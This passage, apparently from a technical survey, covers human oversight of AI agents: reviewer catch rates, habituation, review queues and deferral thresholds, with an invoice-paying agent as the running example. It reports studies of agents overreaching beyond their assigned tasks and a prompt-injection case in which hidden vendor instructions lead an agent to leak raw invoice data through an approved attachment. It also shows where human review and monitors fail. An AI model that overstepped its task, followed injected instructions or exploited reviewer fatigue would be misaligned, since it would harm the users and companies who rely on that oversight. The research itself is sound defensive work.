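The system was tested on one simple game with a fixed list of possible actions. It used the same ε in every situation and needed a person at every turn. The invoice company would have to pay a clerk to look at every payment, and a gain of about 2% over the agent alone might not justify that cost. The company could instead offer the clerk the short list only when the agent is unsure, much as the robot Ren and colleagues tested asks for help only when more than one plausible step remains.

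For the invoice that fits two orders, giving the clerk a short list of orders A and B amounts to asking the clarifying question. If neither order is right, the list has the same weakness as an approval request, because the clerk can't choose an action that isn't listed. Adding "none of these" would let the clerk take over.

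## How accurately people judge the actions deferred to them

The earlier examples assume that the good clerk catches 90% of wrong payments. In three experiments published between August and November 2026, people who reviewed AI agents' actions caught 14% to 76% of the ones they should have stopped. The rate varied with the kind of action and what the reviewer could see, and some evidence suggests that it also falls as the number of reviews grows.

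### Measured catch rates

The lowest of these figures, 13.6%, comes from an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers blocked it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic has since made the default replacement for these prompts on most plans, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

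Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked six of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. And the company doesn't report how often the testers blocked safe commands, so the study gives the catch rate s but not the false-block rate f. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the company's agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

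Data from real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These data are harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose between the two themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

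People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives s ≈ 0.60 and f ≈ 0.06. Under the threshold formula, it would be worth asking a clerk this accurate about an invoice only when the chance of error is between 0.43% and 1.8%, compared with 0.26% to 7.0% for the good clerk.

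Participants in this group blocked some actions far more often than others. They blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12% of the time. Some of those approvals may not be mistakes, because Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't call for as overreach, and a traveller might still welcome the phone call.

Another 35 participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action as it came up (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an overreach action, they approved it two thirds of the time. In 56 cases, the participant had said before writing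 the rules that the agent should never take the action, and in 24 of those they approved it when prompted. A fixed rule of the kind discussed earlier, such as "never pay a new bank account without approval", therefore protects the company only as well as the approver judges each payment.

The simulated day had no real consequences, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

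### Harm that no single step shows

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the attachment with the copying several steps earlier.

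Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see by asking 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, using one of four interfaces. Half of the proposed actions were malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate (s) | False-block rate (f) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
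| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface puts the user's restriction at the top and adds a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It links that statement to the log steps that support it.

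Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 24.2% with the last interface, and most of that improvement came from the extra information. Organisation alone reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may not have helped. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either interface.

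The better-informed reviewers also blocked more legitimate actions. For the invoice agent, switching from the short description to the last interface would still be worthwhile if the chance of a wrong payment is above about 0.19%, not counting the extra reading time.

The statements on the screen were always correct in this experiment. In a separate test without people, the software that produces them detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statements would probably approve most of the 11 it missed.

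Similar problems occur in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises everything in the script. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

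### Rare errors and habituation

Most actions that reach a reviewer are harmless, and this lowers the catch rate even if the reviewer pays full attention. Suppose the clerk notices an odd detail that is five times as common on forged invoices as on genuine ones. If a share p of the payments under review are wrong, the clerk should block this one only if the detail is more than

(1 − p)B / (pL)

times as common on wrong payments as on right ones. With B = 10 and L = 1,000, the required ratio is 0.01 when half of all payments are wrong and about 10 when one in a thousand is. The clerk should therefore block the payment in the first case and approve it in the second, after seeing exactly the same evidence. A catch rate from an experiment in which half the actions were malicious probably won't carry over to normal work for this reason alone.

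The three experiments offer only weak support for this explanation. The catch rate was lowest where bad actions were rarest, with one dangerous command in a whole session, but the participants, tasks and prompts also differed between experiments. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers, when given a short description of each action, had a lower catch rate than Yan's, even though a higher share of the actions they saw were bad.

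Habituation is a separate effect, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

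Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation. But the agents were updated during this period and the study didn't measure code quality, so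 the extra approvals and fewer comments could also reflect justified trust in better code.

A visible failure may briefly restore people's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. In another two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants found and fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the task order varied, but the difference remained after correcting for task difficulty.

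The participants were mostly unaware of their lapses. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers to tell it whether they are still paying attention.

Fewer prompts don't always help, though. In Yan's third group of 44 people, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, leaving people to judge the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of overreach, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. This may be because 18 prompts are too few to tire people.

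### When deferring more catches fewer errors

The standard theory assumes that s doesn't depend on the workload, which implies that sending more payments to the clerk can never reduce the number of errors caught. But if s falls as the number of reviews rises, sending more payments can reduce the number of errors caught.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 payments a week, of which ten are wrong, and sends the n riskiest to the clerk. Leave aside the option of dropping a payment without review. Let the clerk's catch rate be

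s(n) = 0.9 / (1 + n/200),

an illustrative curve that starts at the good clerk's 90% and doesn't come from any of the experiments.

| Payments reviewed (n) | Wrong payments among them | Catch rate | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 82% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 6 | 72% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| 200 | 9 | 45% | 4.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |

Reviewing every payment catches fewer errors than reviewing the 20 riskiest. Deferring more helps only while the number of wrong payments under review grows by a larger percentage than the catch rate falls. Going from 100 reviews to 200 puts 12.5% more wrong payments under review but lowers the catch rate by 25%.

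The agent can no longer decide about each payment separately, because every review makes the others less reliable. At 100 reviews, one more lowers the catch rate by 0.2 percentage points. If eight of the hundred payments are wrong, an average of 0.016 more of them get through, for an expected loss of 16. The threshold formula includes a cost of only 2 for a review and its delay, so an agent that applies it to one payment at a time will ask for review far too often.

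Turan found the same pattern in a simulation with the 125 coding actions described earlier. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each review after that, down to a minimum of 20%. Escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64% of actions, the best share, let through 42% of them. When the reviewer's reliability started to fall only after 50 reviews, the best share to escalate rose to 72%. As Turan acknowledges, these results follow directly from the assumed decline. The closest real measurement is the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, which is too coarse to fit a curve to.

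The catch rate also depends on which actions the agent defers, and this selection can raise or lower it. In the invoice example, 12% of the 50 riskiest payments are wrong, compared with 1% of all payments, so a clerk who sees only those 50 has more reason to be suspicious and should catch a larger share of the errors. But the errors that an automatic filter misses may also be the hardest for people to spot. Anthropic's testers blocked 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, and only 5.2% of those it missed. A company that measures its clerk's catch rate on a random sample of payments could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for the payments the agent defers.

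### Learning how a reviewer's accuracy changes

Some recent versions of learning to defer drop the fixed reviewer. Mou and colleagues let the expert's accuracy depend on t, the position of a case in the working session. With P_t for the probabilities at that point, the optimal rule from the theory becomes: defer when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max p(y | x).

The model's side of the comparison stays the same because the task doesn't change. A recurrent network, which carries memory from one case to the next, estimates the expert's side. At each step, it takes in the new case and whether the expert was right about the most recent deferred one.

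They tested this on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with a rule that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although for one annotator there was too little data to be sure. The method also helped with chest X-rays, where a simulated radiologist tired over each working day, but the researchers had exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

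Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. On the photographs, withholding all information about whether the expert had been right made results worse by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for the invoice company, which may not learn for months whether the clerk approved a forged invoice. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But a system that rarely defers gets little feedback, so it can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer a case to check.

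In these experiments, the expert tires at the same rate however many cases the system defers. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead make the expert's accuracy depend on the workload. Their method, FALCON, treats deferral as a Markov decision process whose state is the current case and the number of cases deferred so far. The simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one test, reviewers peaked at 80 to 100% accuracy and could fall to 40 to 50%. The system learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits. It was more accurate than four methods that assume the reviewer's accuracy is constant, at every level of coverage and on all the image collections tested.

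FALCON can learn to save the reviewer for later, harder cases, which a fixed threshold can't do. But this advantage was measured on simulated people who follow the assumed fatigue curve and don't recover until the next session. Both methods also model someone who answers each case from scratch. A person who approves an agent's actions sees the agent's proposal first, and may have approved the previous fifty. Neither method accounts for the resulting tendency to agree, or for how the rarity of errors affects the person's judgment.

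### Where reviewers do better

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. This suggests that they read the plans, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also describes developers who revise a plan with the agent to steer it away from likely mistakes. The invoice agent could show the clerk the week's list of payments and the rules for matching them, instead of sending a hundred separate prompts.

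An agent can carry out a good plan badly, and an overview of its work can hide this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. When participants in a later study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

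In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions as they watched it work, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

Telling reviewers what they missed may do more than redesigning the screen. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. The share of hidden defects they found and fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice with the tool may explain part of the increase. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If careful review takes nearly twice as long, c in the threshold formula rises along with s.

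The invoice company could measure its clerk's catch rate by copying Anthropic's design and mixing occasional fake invoices, with no payment attached, into the real ones. If the clerk caught 60 out of 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 50% to 70%. The company could then tell the clerk about the 40 that got through. The fakes would also make bad invoices less rare, which might help keep the clerk alert, but the measured rate would apply only while the company kept planting them.

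## Limited reviewers, queues and deferral budgets

Even a clerk who never tires can check only so many invoices a day, so checking one means another waits or goes unchecked. The threshold p\* has so far included the resulting loss as a fixed number.

### Choosing which actions to review

Suppose the agent has n actions to take today and the clerk has time to review k of them. The company should choose the k actions with the largest expected gain from review, leaving out any whose gain is negative. The gain is the value of asking the clerk minus the value of the best thing the agent could do alone, which is either to act or to drop the action. Leaving out the clerk's wages, which the company pays anyway, the earlier formulas give

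gain = (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L − max((1 − p)B − pL, 0).

The table applies this to three payments and the good clerk, who catches 90% of wrong payments and blocks 3% of right ones.

| Payment | p | B | L | Best value without review | Value with review | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small courier bill | 30% | 10 | 20 | 1.0 (pay) | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary invoice, new bank account | 20% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 (drop) | −12.2 | −12.2 |
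| Supplier about to halt deliveries | 1% | 500 | 10,000 | 395 (pay) | 470 | 75 |

If the clerk has time to review only one payment, an agent that ranks payments by uncertainty sends the courier bill and gains 5.2. An agent that ranks them by expected gain sends the urgent payment, which is almost certainly correct, and gains 75. Ranking by expected loss, pL, is worse than either, because it puts the invoice with the new bank account first, and the agent should leave that invoice unpaid.

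If some reviews take longer than others, the agent should rank payments by gain per minute of the clerk's time. This is close to optimal as long as each review takes a small part of the day.

Actions usually arrive one at a time, so the agent can't rank the whole day's list in advance. It can instead use a cutoff, such as the gain of the k-th best action on a typical day. This cutoff approximates the value of the clerk's time, because reviewing one action means giving up a review worth about that much on another. If that value is 5 instead of the 2 assumed earlier for a review and its delay, the deferral threshold for an ordinary invoice rises from 0.26% to 0.59%.

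Researchers also use "budget" in other ways. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), the budget limits how often the system may consult experts during training. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) distinguishes a limit on total spending from a limit on how much each person or model can handle. A system could meet the spending limit by sending every task to one cheap model.

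### The delay one case adds to the others

A daily limit doesn't account for when cases arrive. If ten doubtful invoices come in at once, the last one waits while the clerk reviews the other nine, even if the clerk has nothing to do for the rest of the day.

The simplest model of a review queue is the M/M/1 queue, in which one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Arrivals and review times both vary at random. If an average of λ cases arrive an hour and the reviewer can complete an average of μ an hour, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (μ − λ) hours. The table shows this time for a reviewer who can complete 20 cases an hour.

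| Arrivals per hour | Clerk busy | Mean time in the system | Total delay added by one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours | 80 hours |

The last column follows from the average number of cases in the system, which is the arrival rate times the mean time, or λ / (μ − λ). This is also the total delay that builds up each hour, in hours. Its rate of change as λ rises is

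μ / (μ − λ)²,

which at 18 arrivals an hour is 20 / 2² = 5. The additional case itself spends only half an hour in the system. The other four and a half hours fall on the cases behind it.

The agent should therefore count all the delay each review causes, including the delay to other invoices. Suppose, as before, that a review costs 1 in the clerk's time and an hour of delay costs 0.5 per invoice. At 18 arrivals an hour, the deferral threshold is 0.17% if the agent counts only the invoice's own delay and 0.42% if it counts the delay to all invoices. The difference matters most when the clerk is nearly overloaded. An agent that counts only the invoice's own delay keeps sending ordinary invoices until the average wait reaches the 15 hours calculated earlier, whereas one that counts the total stops at about 18.9 arrivals an hour, when the average wait is still under an hour.

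*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people who check AI drafts. As congestion increases, a draft needs a higher risk of error to be worth checking. This threshold falls when missed errors do more harm or checks are more effective. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) extends the queue to several reviewers. It applies a fixed penalty for each review, plus a congestion penalty that can grow faster than the queue.

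### Deferring to an expert with a backlog

These averages describe a queue over a long period. A system that tracks the current length of the queue can do better by deferring more when it is short and less when it is long. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive the best rule for when a language model should answer a question itself and when it should pass the question to an expert.

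In each round, a question may arrive, and the model produces an answer with a confidence level. The system either gives that answer or puts the question in the experts' queue. The cost of round t is

c_hold · bₜ + c_exp · aₜ + c_err · (1 − aₜ) · eₜ,

where bₜ is the number of questions waiting, aₜ is 1 if the system defers, and eₜ is 1 if the model's answer is wrong. The three constants are the cost of keeping one question waiting for one round, the cost of an expert's review, and the cost of giving a wrong answer.

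The optimal rule is to defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral:

c_err · P(error) > Mₜ(b).

Mₜ(b) is the review cost plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one question to a queue of length b. Saketos and colleagues prove that it never falls as the queue grows. The last round gives a simple example. If the experts finish at most one review per round, with probability μ, then

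M(b) = c_exp + c_hold · ((b + 1) / μ − 1).

With the values from their main experiments (c_err = 1, c_exp = 0.25, c_hold = 0.03 and μ = 0.35), the system should defer when the probability of error is above 31% if the queue is empty, 56% if three questions are waiting, and 91% if seven are. In earlier rounds these thresholds are at least as high, because questions that haven't arrived yet may also have to wait. The queue is full at eight questions, and the system then has to give the model's answer.

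The penalty for congestion affects accuracy as well as waiting time. In a test on synthetic data, raising this penalty (the holding cost) from 0.005 to 0.5 shortened the learning algorithm's average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2. The share of questions deferred fell from 50% to 23%, and the share the system answered correctly fell from 91% to 81%.

### Learning the model's accuracy while the queue moves

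The rule requires the model's accuracy at each confidence level, which the system can estimate only from finished reviews. The algorithm, KL-PBD, takes the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far and applies the optimal rule as if that estimate were correct. For a run of 100,000 rounds, if 90 of 100 reviewed answers at some level were right, the estimate is about 68%. If 900 of 1,000 were right, it is about 84%. A low estimate leads to more deferrals and so to more data, which matters because the system gets no feedback on the answers it gives on its own.

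Regret is measured against the best policy that knows every accuracy and faces the same queue. With K confidence levels and T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to K log(T) / γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any level's accuracy and a threshold at which the decision changes. Without such a gap, regret grows at most like √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do much better in general. When an accuracy is very close to a threshold, the system needs many reviews to find out which side the accuracy is on, but a wrong decision there adds very little regret.

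The algorithm was tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions for the largest of three models, Qwen3-4B.

| Questions | KL-PBD | Less cautious variant | Takes confidence at face value | Ignores the queue |
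|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 256 | 71 |
| NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 232 | 4,985 |
| MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,579 | 5,248 |

A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so a regret of 100 equals one more wrong answer per thousand questions. Ignoring the queue did little harm on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed help, but it was by far the worst choice on the other two sets. Treating the model's confidence as its probability of being right failed on the medical questions, because the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed.

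Across all three models, the less cautious variant had the lowest regret in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. KL-PBD, the version the theorems cover, had higher regret than the method that trusts the confidence score in three of the nine. If a company already has a well-calibrated score, learning during use may add more regret than it prevents for a long time.

Another test on the medical questions varied the experts' speed. No queue formed when the experts finished every question before the next arrived, so methods that accounted for the queue had no advantage. When the experts finished a question in only one round in five, methods that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time, and their regret was more than 200 times that of the less cautious variant.

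### If the expert can be wrong

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, which affects both the rule and the learning. With a fallible expert, the rule should compare the model's error rate with the expert's, as learning to defer does. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of some kind of question and the expert on 20%. With an empty queue in the last round, the rule above defers, because 40% exceeds the 31% threshold. But deferring lowers the chance of error by only 20 percentage points, less than the 31 needed to justify it.

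The algorithm also learns the model's accuracy from the experts' answers. If an expert is wrong, the algorithm counts a right answer from the model as an error. Suppose the clerk labels invoices as genuine or forged and is right 80% of the time, while the agent is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of invoices. The algorithm would estimate the agent's accuracy at 74% and the clerk's at 100%, so it would send the clerk too much work. More answers from the clerk wouldn't correct this. The company would need some outcomes that don't depend on the clerk, such as suppliers' complaints about missing payments.

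A long queue might also make reviewers hurry or tire, and the rule doesn't account for the resulting drop in accuracy.

### Content moderation

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a system that decides whether to remove each new post on a social platform and whether to send it for human review. The system also decides which waiting post the reviewers see next. The decision to remove a post or leave it up stands while the post waits. Reviewers are scarce, and the paper cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers.

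Suppose one post arrives in each period and the reviewers finish a review in half of the periods. If the platform relies on its model alone, reviewers correct none of the model's mistakes. If it sends every post for review, the queue grows without limit, and eventually most posts lose their audience before a reviewer sees them. A fixed threshold for review can also leave every mistake uncorrected, because every post might fall just below it.

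Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that admits a post for review if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the expected harm per period from leaving the first decision unreviewed, ℓ is the number of periods the post stays relevant, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The longer the queue, the greater the expected harm must be to justify a review, and the constant β sets this trade-off. Reviewers take their next post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

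In one of their simulations, the model rated one type of post as almost certainly harmless and another as nearly as likely to be harmful as harmless. With the β they recommend, the rule admits a post of the first type only if at most one is waiting, and a post of the second type only if at most five are. The rule's regret stayed close to zero while the number of reviewers switched between nine and two. A policy that was given the number of available reviewers but not the length of the queue did much worse.

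The system must also learn how harmful each type is. Lykouris and Weng describe a case where half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Texts stay relevant much longer, so the system sends more of them to review, their queue is always longer, and the reviewers never reach a video. With no data on videos, the system leaves them all up. The solution is a second queue for types the system can't yet classify with confidence, which has room for one post and which reviewers check first.

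The invoice company could borrow the idea of accounting for how long a decision matters. Approving a supplier's new bank account affects every later payment to that supplier, so it deserves a review even when the queue is long. The provisional decision is harder to carry over, because a platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but the only easily reversible decision about a payment is to delay it. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right, and name imperfect reviewers as an open problem.

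### Several reviewers with different limits

With more than one reviewer, the system also has to choose who gets each case. Standard learning to defer picks the reviewer most likely to be right about it, so if one reviewer is better than the others on every kind of case, that reviewer gets every case.

Sending a case to the next-best clerk once the best one is full can waste the best clerk's time. Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, can each take one of two invoices. Anna has a 95% chance of being right about the first and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Anna takes the first because she is better at it than Ben, Ben gets the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the invoices raises this to 1.80.

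Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch of cases at once between a classifier and human analysts. One model estimates the probability that the classifier is right about each case, and another does the same for each analyst. A constraint solver then finds the assignment with the highest total of these probabilities that keeps each analyst within their daily limit. The company can change those limits without retraining the models, for instance when an analyst is ill. The training data need only one analyst's decision per case.

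The experiment used artificial bank-account applications that a fraud filter had flagged, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier to review them. The tested method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it clearly beat the method that sends a case to the next-best analyst once the best one is full. In the sixth, that comparison was inconclusive, and the tested method did no better than assigning cases at random. The two methods also modeled the analysts differently, which may explain some of the improvement. The classifier had to take about a tenth of the cases, the same share as each analyst, so the experiment tested who should get a case more than how many cases to defer.

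Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and show whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

### What a full queue should mean for an agent

When the queue in Saketos and colleagues' model is full, the system gives its own answer. That may be acceptable for a quiz question, but an agent that did the same would act without review when doubtful cases are most numerous. If the clerk is unavailable, the invoice agent should leave an invoice unpaid when its chance of error is above the 0.99% calculated earlier. If the agent paid by default, a fraudster would also have a reason to flood the clerk with trivial queries before sending a forged invoice.

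Acting is the better default when delay causes the harm, as when the agent tries to recall a payment from a thief's account. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time during which an action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, it recommends adding reviewers, changing the rule for when to escalate, blocking that kind of action, or refusing by default. But many reviews can come too late even when the average wait is short enough. At 18 arrivals an hour, cases in the M/M/1 queue take 30 minutes on average, but 13.5% take more than an hour. If the bank can recall money only within the first hour, about one request in seven would come too late. Urgent cases should go to the front of the queue or bypass it.

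At 18 arrivals an hour, a second clerk would cut the average time per invoice from 30 minutes to under four. The clerk would cost 20 an hour, the working-time cost of 20 reviews. Shorter waits alone would justify that only if an hour's delay cost more than about 2.5 per invoice. At the 0.5 assumed above they would not, so the company would also need enough additional invoices worth reviewing to keep the second clerk busy.

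Waiting helps only if the clerk will be less busy later. If doubtful invoices arrive at 25 an hour and the clerk can handle 20, the backlog grows by 40 in an eight-hour day, whether the invoices sit in the queue or the agent holds them and tries again later. The company then has to raise the threshold or add reviewers.

The agent can also do other work in the meantime, which wastes less time but can lengthen the queue. If a company runs ten agents and each stops until the clerk answers, at most ten cases can be waiting, whereas agents that carry on keep adding cases. Limiting each agent's unanswered requests would let it do some other work without overwhelming the clerk.

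An answer can also arrive too late to rely on. If the clerk approves a payment three hours after the agent asked, the supplier may have sent a corrected invoice by then, so the agent should check again before it pays.

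## Risk and coverage over a whole trajectory

The clerk's queue depends on how many steps the agent defers. The company also wants to know how many invoices the agent will finish without asking anyone, and how many will go wrong at some step. Per-step rates can be very misleading about both.

### Counting steps, tasks and stakes

Suppose a task has T steps. Let dₜ be 1 if the agent defers step t and 0 if it acts alone. Let uₜ be 1 if the action that takes effect at step t is unacceptable and 0 otherwise, and let wₜ be the weight of the step, such as the time it takes or the money at stake.

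Suppose the agent handles 100 invoices. Each is a task of 50 steps, and the last step is the payment. The agent asks the clerk to approve 40 of the payments, which account for 90% of the money, and does everything else alone. Six of its unreviewed actions are unacceptable, spread over four tasks. In a fifth task, the clerk approves a forged invoice. A person would need one minute for each ordinary step and five minutes for a payment.

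| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Step coverage | E[Σ(1 − dₜ)] / E[T] | 99.2% |
| Trajectory coverage | P(the agent finishes the task and every dₜ = 0) | 60% |
| Selective risk per executed step | E[Σ(1 − dₜ)uₜ] / E[Σ(1 − dₜ)] | 0.12% |
| Task risk | P(uₜ = 1 for at least one t) | 5% |
| Autonomous share, by time | E[Σwₜ(1 − dₜ)] / E[Σwₜ] | 96.3% |
| Autonomous share, by money | the same, with money as wₜ | 10% |

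A vendor could truthfully advertise this agent as 99.2% autonomous with a 0.12% error rate, even though it moves only a tenth of the money on its own and one task in twenty contains an unacceptable action. Task risk includes the forged invoice that the clerk approved, but selective risk doesn't, because the agent deferred that step.

Trajectory coverage doesn't measure whether the work was good. *G-CARB* reports a similar quantity, the share of tasks an agent completes before any handoff, and notes that a completed task may also have caused harm.

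### Fifty steps at 1% each

If each step of a 50-step task has an independent 1% chance of error, all 50 steps are right with probability 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%, so the task risk is 39.5%. Deferrals compound in the same way. An agent that defers 5% of steps at random has a step coverage of 95%, but it finishes only 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% of tasks without deferring.

To bring the task risk down to 1%, the company would need an error rate of about 0.02% per step, so deferral would have to prevent 98% of the errors. To leave 90% of tasks uninterrupted, the agent could defer only about one step in 475.

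If steps are not independent, the same step rates can produce very different results for whole tasks. In a 50-step task, an error rate of 1% per step means an average of half an error per task. The task risk can then be anywhere from 1%, if the errors are all concentrated in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. A deferral rate of 5% per step allows a trajectory coverage anywhere from zero to 95%.

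The product rule, which multiplies the success rates of the steps, can therefore greatly overstate the task risk, but it can't understate it nearly as much. If the step error rates are right and every harmful task contains at least one step that counts as an error, the true risk is at most about 1.6 times the figure from the product rule, however the errors depend on one another.

### Correlated and recoverable errors

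Errors tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others and because one mistake leads to another. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their successes, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the probability that both succeed as

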